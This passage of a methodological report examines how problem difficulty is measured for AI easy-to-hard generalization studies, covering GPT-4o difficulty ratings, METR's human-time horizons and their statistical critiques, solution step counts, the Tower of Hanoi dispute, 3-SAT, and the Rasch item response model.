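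They interpret the mismatch as a gap between human and machine difficulty, and label the DeepMath scores "human-rated" in their table. But GPT-4o produced the scores, so the mismatch could just as well come from GPT-4o's mistakes. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes the dataset as having "meticulously annotated" difficulty, and uses the scores to train a probe that predicts difficulty from a model's internal states. Such a probe learns to predict GPT-4o's ratings, which may not match what people or other models find hard.

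The scores also affect training experiments. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, trained small models to imitate stronger ones, using either grade-school problems or the hardest slice of DeepMath-103K. Training on either set gave over 80% of the gain from a standard mixed dataset, which they take as evidence that the difficulty of the training problems matters little. Their main experiments measure difficulty by the stronger model's success rate, but the DeepMath comparison depends on GPT-4o's ratings. Moderate rating errors wouldn't matter there, because grade-school problems are so much easier. They would matter more for a split within DeepMath, say between levels 5 and 8, where misrated problems on both sides would make the real difficulty gap smaller than the rated one.

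## Does the time a person needs measure difficulty for an AI?

An experimenter can measure how hard a problem is by timing people as they solve it, instead of asking them to judge its difficulty. Human time is how long a person with the relevant skill takes to complete a task successfully. Unlike grades and ratings, it has a unit, so a two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task in any subject. But a task that takes a person a long time isn't necessarily hard for an AI system.

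Most of the evidence on this question comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method, which rates each software task by how long a person needs to complete it and then finds how long a task each AI can handle.

### From timed attempts to a time horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks, nearly all from three collections. HCAST contains software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench has seven research engineering tasks in machine learning, all rated at eight hours. Software Atomic Actions has 66 single-step tasks that take seconds. Picking out the shell script from four file names, one of the easiest tasks, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing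 trading strategies takes eight hours. A program scores every attempt. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task typically gets about four attempts, and METR defines its human time as the geometric mean of the times of the successful ones. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. The ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes, because it gives the slowest person more weight. For RE-Bench, Kwa and colleagues fixed the time at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

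Each AI then attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight attempts per task, and METR later routinely used six, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the AI takes.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which relates an AI's chance of success to human time:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

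Here *p* is the AI's probability of success, *t* is the human time in minutes, and α and β are numbers fitted to the AI's results. Each doubling of human time lowers the left side by β. The left side is zero when success and failure are equally likely, and the human time at that point is the 50% time horizon. Setting the right side to zero gives *t* = 2^(α/β).

Suppose an AI has α = 4.2 and β = 0.7. Its 50% time horizon is 2⁶ minutes, or 64 minutes. For a task that takes a person four hours, log₂ 240 is about 7.9, so the log-odds of success are about −1.3 and the AI has a 21% chance of success. For an 80% chance, the log-odds have to be about 1.39, which gives a human time of about 16 minutes. This fourfold drop is realistic, as Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

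Item response theory (IRT) uses a similar curve but estimates a problem's difficulty from the results of the same solvers whose ability it measures. METR instead bases difficulty on the time people need, so its method works only if that time tracks difficulty for AIs.

On these tasks, human time measures difficulty for an AI fairly well. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about four fifths of the variation in the average success rate of all their models (R² of about 0.8). The fit is much looser for a single AI on tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

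Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AIs. If human time determined an AI's chance of success, as the logistic curve assumes, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. An AI's 50% success rate therefore largely reflects a mixture of tasks it can do and tasks it can't, and human time doesn't distinguish between them.

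### Which people and which attempts count

METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks, or about 66, and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Estimates were more common for long tasks, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. The rating of a long task is therefore usually an expert's judgment expressed in hours, and it can be wrong in the same ways as other expert ratings.

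Another weakness of the timed tasks is that METR leaves failed attempts out of the calculation. If two people finish a task in two hours and two others give up after six, its human time is two hours. In the original study, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at tasks that take seconds, but in only 286 of 558 at the longer ones.

For an easy-to-hard study, how often skilled people fail a task may be more informative than how long they take when they succeed, because the failure rate is a closer measure of supervision difficulty. An eight-hour task that everyone finishes costs more to label than a one-hour task that half of the experts fail, but its label will probably be more reliable.

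In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to see how much these choices matter. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so a two-hour horizon would become roughly two and a half to three hours. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A two-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours.

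METR also estimates how quickly AI is improving by calculating how long the horizons take to double. These doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. If all human times are too short by the same factor, all horizons are too short by that factor, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same.

An error that affects mainly the short or the long tasks is more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If METR had, the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short relative to those for easier tasks, and the horizons of recent models would have grown faster than the published trend.

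Kwa and colleagues may have encountered an error of this kind when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs and feature requests from large open-source projects. Horizons on this benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same period. SWE-bench Verified includes estimates of how long each task would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues suggest that these estimates may be too low, especially for the easier tasks, which would make the weaker models' horizons too short and make growth look too fast.

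Human time also depends heavily on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues had contractors and the regular maintainers fix the same issues in METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. The AI systems' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The contractors may be the fairer comparison, because an AI that sees the code for the first time is in much the same position as they are.

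If contractors always took the same multiple of a maintainer's time, both groups would put the tasks in the same order, and an easy/hard split would not depend on whose time was used. With ratios between 5 and 18, the order can differ. Suppose one task takes a maintainer 10 minutes and a contractor 18 times as long, while another takes a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 5 times as long. The contractor then needs three hours for the first task and 100 minutes for the second.

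### The stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They gave each task a difficulty of its own, θ, which they estimated from the AIs' results together with the human time:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − βθ

θ = *f*(log₂ *t*) + family effect + task effect

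The function *f* converts human time into difficulty. It can be curved, but it can't decrease as human time increases. METR sorts its tasks into 79 families of related tasks, and the family effect allows a whole family to be harder or easier than expected from its human times. The task effect does the same for a single task. METR's approach amounts to assuming that *f* is a straight line and leaving out both effects.

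The fitted *f* is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a 30-minute task in the suite is barely harder for an AI than a 2-minute task. An AI can therefore progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A more flexible curve always fits the data used to fit it at least as well as a less flexible one, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on tasks left out of the fitting. They split the task families into five groups, fitted the curves on four and predicted the AIs' results on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. Their model predicted better on all 12 measures of accuracy than a version of METR's model that used the same β for every AI. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes,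 where the two curves differ. The two models gave almost the same results for the strongest AIs. For most individual AIs, the difference was too small to rule out chance, so the evidence for the flat stretch depends on pooling all 26.

The flat stretch may also help explain a large revision in METR's figures. When METR enlarged its suite, the estimated horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. If 4-minute and 8-minute tasks are about equally hard, a small change in the results can greatly change the estimated horizon.

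Nguyen and Fithian draw two tests from this for any measure meant to represent difficulty. The first, predictiveness, is whether the measure predicts success at all. Suppose AI A has a horizon of 4 minutes and AI B a horizon of 15. If B is only slightly more likely than A to succeed at either 4-minute or 15-minute tasks, B's longer horizon doesn't mean much. Their rule of thumb is that *f* should be steep enough for human time to account for about half of the variation in difficulty. METR's suite passes easily as a whole but not between 2 and 30 minutes.

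The second test, comparability, is whether equal steps on the measure mean equal steps in difficulty. METR's suite fails this test because of the flat stretch. This failure matters most to a study of how generalization weakens as the difficulty gap widens.

They also found that METR's published time horizons correspond almost perfectly (R² = 0.996) to a rescaled version of the abilities, α, in their own model. This match was closer than the one between METR's horizons and the time horizons from their model. METR's trend may therefore be a better guide to the AIs' general ability on these tasks than to the length of task they have an even chance of completing.

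A flat stretch could mislead an easy-to-hard study. Suppose an experimenter counts tasks of 2 to 5 minutes as easy and tasks of 15 to 30 minutes as hard. The human times differ by a factor of at least three, but the two sets are about equally difficult for an AI. Training on the easy set should then work about as well as training on the hard set, and the Supervision Gap Recovered would be close to 100%. The experimenter would report excellent easy-to-hard generalization even though the hard tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI than the easy ones.

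Sorting tasks into many bins by human time would give an experimenter a different false impression. A model trained on 2-minute tasks might do equally well in every bin up to 30 minutes and then get steadily worse. This would look like a limit on how far training carries over, but it would be caused by measuring difficulty by human time.

Both problems disappear if the easy set ends below 2 minutes and the hard set starts well above 30. Cutoffs at fixed percentiles, which Hase and colleagues used for measures without natural breaks, could easily fall inside the flat stretch. But if the split is meant to reflect the cost of labels, the flat stretch doesn't matter, because a 30-minute task takes 15 times as much paid work as a 2-minute one, however hard each is for an AI.

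### Other kinds of task

BRIDGE, a method published in February 2026, estimates difficulty from the models' answers alone and then compares it with human time. On METR's tasks, the estimated difficulty follows the logarithm of human time with an R² of 0.81. This is compatible with Nguyen and Fithian, because a straight line can fit well over a range from seconds to many hours and still miss a flat stretch in the middle. If the relationship also held for other kinds of task, researchers could estimate human times from model results instead of timing people.

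Nguyen and Fithian, however, cite two cases from other kinds of task in which human time predicted AI success poorly. In the first, METR tried in 2025 to extend its method to questions about videos, but the correlation was so low that METR doubted whether a time horizon was meaningful. The second is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens et al., 2026), which used thousands of evaluations by workers to examine a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

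With videos, the likely reason is that human time mostly measures the length of the video, since a person has to watch it before answering. A simple question about an hour-long video takes an hour, far longer than the few minutes needed for a subtle question about a one-minute clip.

METR's rules for software tasks exclude much of this kind of length. A task has to be a coherent piece of work that can't easily be split into independent parts. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and it doesn't count finding a few facts in ten million words of text as a long task either. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems. The close relationship between human time and difficulty therefore comes partly from how METR chose its tasks, and a dataset collected without such rules may not show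 it.

Even within METR's suite, tasks that take people the same time can differ in difficulty for an AI. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task is novel or the environment changes while the AI is working. Among tasks with the same human time, the models did worse on the messier ones. Messiness may slow human contractors too, but the human time already includes that delay, so messiness seems to hinder the AIs more than the human time reflects.

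Tasks that take a person an hour also differ in difficulty for an AI from one field to another. METR found similar exponential growth of time horizons in several other domains, but the horizons differed in length, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If an experimenter combined software and office tasks in one dataset and split it at two hours, the cutoff would mark a different difficulty for each kind of task, just as a level in MATH means different things in different subjects.

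Even when human time poorly predicts how well AIs do on tasks, those tasks can still fall on a single scale of difficulty for AIs, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. They suspect that something other than human time may be the better measure in robotics.

### Tasks that take a week

Time horizons have grown so quickly that METR has repeatedly run short of long tasks. The table shows 50% horizons on the suite of 228 tasks.

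| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five figures are from METR's January 2026 release. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. The last figure is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the figure of 12 hours literally. The suite contains few very long tasks, many of the times people need for these are guesses rather than measurements, and the best models now solve nearly everything in the suite. When an AI rarely fails, it is hard to estimate where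 its success rate would drop to 50%. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks that call for judgment. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

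Timing people on such tasks requires many hours of work. The more than 800 attempts in the original study took 2,529 hours in total. Four attempts at a single 40-hour task would take 160 hours if everyone worked to the end. If people failed as often as they did on the longer tasks in that study, only about two of the four attempts would produce a usable time. If METR relies on estimates for these tasks as heavily as it did for those of eight hours or more, the upper end of the scale will depend mostly on expert judgment.

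Difficulty also may not keep rising with human time as it has so far. We might expect it to, because longer tasks usually have more steps at which an AI can fail. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why tasks longer than those in the old suite should continue the straight line, and the next part of the curve could be unusually flat or steep. If it were flat from one day to one week, a study that trained an AI on one-day tasks and tested it on one-week tasks would have the same problem as one comparing 5-minute tasks with 20-minute tasks.

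## Do more steps or larger instances make a problem harder?

An experimenter can count the steps in a problem's solution, or use a number that controls the step count, such as the number of digits in a multiplication problem, instead of timing people. These structural measures don't require anyone's opinion or test results, but most depend on choosing a particular way to solve the problem.

### Steps in a written solution

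Hase and colleagues counted the steps in each GSM8K problem's worked solution. For StrategyQA, they counted the facts a solver has to combine. For example, "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" requires knowing roughly when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared. They classed questions with one or two facts as easy and those with four or five as hard. Llama-2-70b did worse on GSM8K problems with more steps and on StrategyQA questions with more facts.

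The number of steps in a problem depends on how someone solves it. One person might add up the numbers from 1 to 100 with 99 additions, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. People who use the same method can also divide it into steps differently. In one GSM8K problem, John pays a driving service $2 a mile to take him 30 miles each way to and from work, five days a week for 50 weeks, plus a $150 bonus every month. Hase and colleagues describe this as an eight-step problem. Llama-2-70b reached the correct answer, $31,800 a year, with five calculations, and a confident pupil could do it in one line. Under Hase and colleagues' cutoffs, the problem belongs to the hard set if it has eight steps, but to neither the easy nor the hard set if it has five.

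A step count also treats all steps as equally hard. A two-step problem that depends on an unusual idea can be harder than a problem that takes ten additions.

### Depth and width

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used a more detailed measure, the computation graph. Each number in the calculation is a node, and arrows connect it to the numbers calculated from it. To calculate 7 × 49, a pupil multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6. Then 7 times 4 is 28, adding the 6 gives 34, and writing 34 in front of the 3 gives 343.

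The depth of the graph is the length of the longest chain from the input to the answer. Here that chain runs from the digits through 63, 6 and 34 to 343, so the depth is four. Width is based on the most common distance between a node and the input, and is meant to capture how many intermediate results the solver has to keep track of at once. A related measure, average parallelism, is the number of nodes divided by the depth. This graph has nine nodes, including the three digits, so its average parallelism is 9/4, or 2.25.

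These measures also depend on the method used to solve the problem. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but the depth is seven if the solver adds them one at a time and three if it adds them in pairs. Dziri and colleagues based their multiplication graphs on the schoolbook method, so the graphs don't describe what a model is doing if it multiplies another way.

"Faith and Fate" used computation graphs, which represent the steps in solving a problem, in an early easy-to-hard experiment. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million small multiplications, GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones. Training it on the intermediate steps as well didn't help on problems with deeper or wider graphs. GPT-3 is long out of date, and the experiment didn't include a model trained on the larger problems, so the supervision gap recovered (SGR) can't be calculated.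 Hase and colleagues consider such failures compatible with their own results, because a model trained on easy problems can do badly on hard ones and still get most of the benefit that hard training data would have given it.

### If every step can fail

The simplest explanation for why more steps make a problem harder is that each step is another chance to make a mistake. If a solver gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the answer, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 95%, the solver completes 10 steps about 60% of the time and 20 steps about 36% of the time.

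Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this model to METR's software tasks, with minutes of human time in place of steps. If an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. That amount, the half-life, is the AI's 50% time horizon. Ord found that the model fits about as well as METR's logistic curve with one fitted number instead of two, but he didn't test the fit formally.

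The constant-failure-rate model predicts that an AI's 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured about a quarter (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considers within the margin of error. The model's predictions differ more from those of the logistic curve on long tasks. For an AI with a 50% horizon of 64 minutes, the model predicts a 7% success rate on a four-hour task, while the logistic curve worked out earlier gives 21%.

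The model no longer holds if the solver can correct mistakes. Suppose the solver with 95% success per step corrects four out of five mistakes. Only 1% of steps then leave a mistake uncorrected, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. This may be why people's success rates in METR's data fell more slowly than the model predicts. People succeeded about half the time on tasks lasting an hour and a half. From that, the model would predict 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but the actual rate was above 20%.

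Another possible reason Ord gives is that the data combine people of different ability. Suppose one person has a 90% chance of completing each step and another has a 50% chance. Their average success rate is 70% for one step and about 17% for ten, with nearly all the ten-step successes coming from the stronger person. A single solver with a 70% chance per step would complete ten steps only about 3% of the time.

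Tasks with different failure rates have the same effect. METR's tasks seem to differ in this way, since an AI's repeated attempts at the same task usually either all succeed or all fail. The half-life may still describe an AI's average success rate reasonably well, but it doesn't reliably predict whether the AI can do a particular task.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player has to move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, and put the others back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

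The solution to the Tower of Hanoi is long, but finding it requires no search. The player moves the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction, and then makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Repeating these two moves solves a puzzle of any size.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, around seven or eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models also began to reason for less time, although their limits allowed more. Giving them the algorithm made no meaningful difference, which suggests that they struggled to carry out the moves rather than to find them.

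Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment measured whether the models would write long answers. At about 10 tokens (short pieces of text) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 disks. The models failed well before that, but some had explicitly stopped to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

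Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the models usually make their first mistake long before running out of space. With eight disks, the first mistake came around move 40 of 255. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Lawsen's explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still failed at around eight disks, so the length of the answer can't be the whole explanation.

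A constant failure rate per move doesn't explain the results either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. If that means 98% success over 31 moves, its success rate over the 255 moves for eight disks should be about 85%, but it was near zero. It also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, although an early mistake would be equally likely in both puzzles if the failure rate were constant.

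Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve a collapse of reasoning. They suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which picks out the relevant parts of the text, is slightly inaccurate, and that these inaccuracies build up over a long repetitive task until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has two fitted numbers, *r* for the amount of noise and *q* for the number of ways to go wrong. For *q* = 2, it simplifies to

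accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*rc*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. Accuracy stays near 100% for short tasks and then falls quickly. If *r* is set to give 98% accuracy at 31 moves, the formula gives about 6% at 255, much closer to what happened. They tested the full formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It generally fitted well, but with systematic deviations in some cases and a complete failure in one.

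The Tower of Hanoi can be easy or hard for a model depending on what it has to produce. Splitting up the work makes much longer solutions possible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested a system called MAKER on the puzzle, which takes just over a million moves with 20 disks. To have even a 50% chance of finishing without correcting any errors, a solver would have to average no more than about one mistake per 1.5 million moves. *LEAD* (2026) attributes failures on long tasks to a "no-recovery bottleneck". Like Shojaee and colleagues, it supplies the best strategy in the prompt to test execution separately from search.

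Models released after the original dispute still failed once puzzles passed a certain size. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found sharp drops in performance, often of more than 50%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the sizes at which models fail have probably changed.

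In the Tower of Hanoi, ordinary slips would make accuracy fall abruptly as disks are added, because each disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A solver that makes a mistake on 0.5% of moves succeeds 86% of the time with five disks, 28% with eight and less than 1% with ten. This counts against the hypothesis that accuracy should fall gradually if a model truly reasons and abruptly if it relies on pattern matching.

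### Large instances can be easy

River Crossing, another of the original puzzles, shows that a larger instance can be easier than a small one. Several actors, each with an agent, have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues increased the number of pairs but kept the boat at three seats, which makes the puzzle impossible with six or more pairs. Lawsen pointed out that they had marked models as failing on these impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those cases, but noted that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

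If the boat has four seats, the river-crossing puzzle can be solved for any number of pairs. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they keep repeating this without separating anyone from their agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved this version for 100 pairs, which takes almost 200 crossings, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. Splitting these puzzles by number of pairs would therefore put some of the easiest ones in the hard set.

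A larger instance of the logic problem 3-SAT can be easier than a smaller one. Each instance is a set of conditions, called clauses, on variables that can be true or false. A clause offers three alternatives, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the solver has to determine whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. If a program generates the clauses at random, instances with few clauses per variable are usually easy because they have many solutions. With very many clauses per variable, it is easier to show that there is no solution. The hardest instances are typically near 4.3 clauses per variable, where about half have a solution. An instance with 1,000 variables and 2,000 clauses is therefore normally much easier for a computer than one with 300 variables and 1,280 clauses.

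Utsho and colleagues list the ratio of clauses to variables as a measure of complexity for Boolean satisfiability. Problems get harder as this ratio rises, but only up to a peak, after which they get easier. Two problems of the same size and ratio can also differ greatly in difficulty, and a huge problem can be easy if a few of its clauses plainly contradict each other.

Computer scientists usually measure how quickly the time needed to solve a problem's worst instances grows with their size. But the measured growth rate depends on the best algorithm known. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the worst 3-SAT problems with *n* variables take at least 2^(δ*n*) steps, for some fixed δ above zero. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that a machine-checked proof accompanied the refutation, and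 Anthropic published its refutation as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The exponent in the new bound grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*.

Anyone who rated 3-SAT problems by the best known worst-case growth would have had to rate them as easier that month, although the problems hadn't changed. The result is about growth as *n* becomes very large, so it doesn't mean that a particular problem with 300 variables became quicker to solve.

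### Training on small instances and testing on large ones

Despite these drawbacks, size parameters are very convenient. An experimenter can generate as many problems as needed, make them larger whenever models improve, and have a program check the answers, so nobody has to label anything, even a Tower of Hanoi solution with a million moves. But because their answers are so easy to check, these problems are poor stand-ins for ones whose answers people can't check.

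In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), Wang, Ma and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to restore a 2×2 Rubik's Cube. They measured difficulty by the number of rotations used to scramble the cube. The table shows the share of cubes the model restored when the test cubes were scrambled with more rotations than the training cubes.

| Rotations in training | 2 in test | 3 in test | 4 in test | 5 in test |
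|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 31% | 13% | 12% |
| 2 | – | 43% | 35% | 19% |
| 3 | – | – | 58% | 45% |

Training carried over to harder cubes, but less as the difficulty gap widened. The decline was uneven. After training on one rotation, the model did almost equally well on two and three rotations but much worse on four.

Their main results allow an estimate of the SGR for cubes with three rotations. The untrained model restored 4% of these cubes, and a model trained on them restored 90%. If the training was otherwise the same, the SGR is (43 − 4) / (90 − 4), or 45%, for training on two rotations, and 31% for training on one. Both are well below the 70% to 100% that Hase and colleagues found on their question sets, probably because the models in that study had already learned much of the material and a few examples were enough to draw it out, whereas Qwen could barely restore a cube before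 training.

The number of turns used to scramble a cube is only an upper limit on how hard it is to solve. Three quarter turns of one side in the same direction have the same effect as one quarter turn in the other direction. Every position of a 2×2 cube can be solved in at most 14 quarter turns, so adding more turns to the scramble eventually stops making it harder.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* measured the size of planning problems in which the model has to work out the shortest time a job can take when some steps can run in parallel. Size is the number of steps plus the number of links between them in a graph of the job. Training on small graphs improved results on larger ones with every method except fine-tuning on answers alone, but accuracy still fell as the graphs grew.

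Graph size does not account for other sources of difficulty. In one example, about collecting a bacteria sample, the graph has only two routes, which take the same time. A model trained on both graphs and written problems found both routes but added the minutes and seconds incorrectly, answering 55 minutes 30 seconds instead of 37 minutes 35 seconds.

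## How is difficulty estimated from who solves what?

An experimenter can estimate a problem's difficulty by giving it to many people or models and recording who solves it. The simplest such measure is the pass rate, the share who succeed. But a pass rate depends on who attempted the problem. If 60% of olympiad contestants solve one problem and 50% of all high-school students solve another, the first is almost certainly harder. Item response theory (IRT) corrects for this by estimating the solvers' abilities together with the problems' difficulties.

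### The Rasch model

The simplest IRT model comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. Rasch wanted a comparison between two problems to come out the same whichever solvers attempted them. In terms of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), this means that if one solver's odds are three times better on problem A than on problem B, every other solver's odds must be three times better too. On a logarithmic scale the constant ratio becomes a constant difference, so the log-odds have to be one number for the solver minus another for the problem:

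ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

Here *p* is the probability of success, *a* is the solver's ability and *d* is the problem's difficulty. Solving for *p* gives the Rasch model:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *d*)))

Ability and difficulty have the same unit, the logit. The table shows the chance of success for three solvers on three problems.

| | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
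| Ability 0 | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Ability 1 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Ability 2 | 88% | 73% | 50% |

A problem's difficulty is the ability at which a solver has an even chance of solving it. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the table unchanged. This means the researcher has to choose where zero is.

Researchers see only right and wrong answers, so they have to estimate difficulty from those. With two problems, they can do this by hand. Suppose 60 models solve only the first problem and 20 solve only the second. For a model with ability *a*, the odds of solving only the first rather than only the second are exp(*a* − *d*₁) / exp(*a* − *d*₂), which simplifies to exp(*d*₂ − *d*₁) because the ability cancels out. The ratio of 60 to 20 estimates this quantity, so the second problem is estimated to be ln 3, or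 about 1.10 logits, harder than the first.

With more problems, researchers usually look for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Fitting all the abilities and difficulties at once exaggerates the differences. In the example with two problems, it would give 2.20 logits instead of 1.10. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) describes two remedies: assuming that abilities follow a bell curve, or comparing only solvers with the same total score. The error shrinks as the number of problems grows, so it hardly matters for a benchmark with a thousand questions.

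### When the pass rate is enough

If every solver attempts every problem, the Rasch model ranks the problems in exactly the same order as the pass rate. To see why, let *x* be 1 if solver *i* solves problem *j* and 0 if not. The logarithm of the probability of all the answers is then the sum, over all solvers and problems, of

*x*ᵢⱼ(*a*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ) − ln(1 + exp(*a*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ))

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each difficulty is zero, which gives

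*n*ⱼ = Σᵢ 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ)))

where *n*ⱼ is the number of solvers who solved problem *j*. The right side is the number of successes that the model predicts, so the best-fitting difficulty makes the predicted number equal to the actual one. If everyone attempted everything, the sum includes the same solvers for every problem, and it always gets smaller as *d*ⱼ increases. A problem with more successes must therefore have a lower difficulty, and two problems with equally many successes must have the same difficulty.

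A problem's difficulty under the Rasch model depends only on how many solvers succeeded. A problem that only the ten strongest models solved gets the same difficulty as one that only the ten weakest solved. The Rasch model therefore puts problems in the same order as their pass rates, but it changes the spacing between them. If the solvers are all about equally able, a drop in the pass rate from 50% to 27% is one logit, and so is a drop from 12% to 5%. An easy/hard split at fixed percentiles uses only the order, so the easy and hard sets would contain the same problems under either measure.

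The Rasch model becomes useful for ranking problems when some answers are missing. Suppose researchers test 100 weaker and 100 stronger models, all equally able within their group, but give each group only two of three problems. The table shows how many models succeed.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Problem C |
|---|---|---|---|
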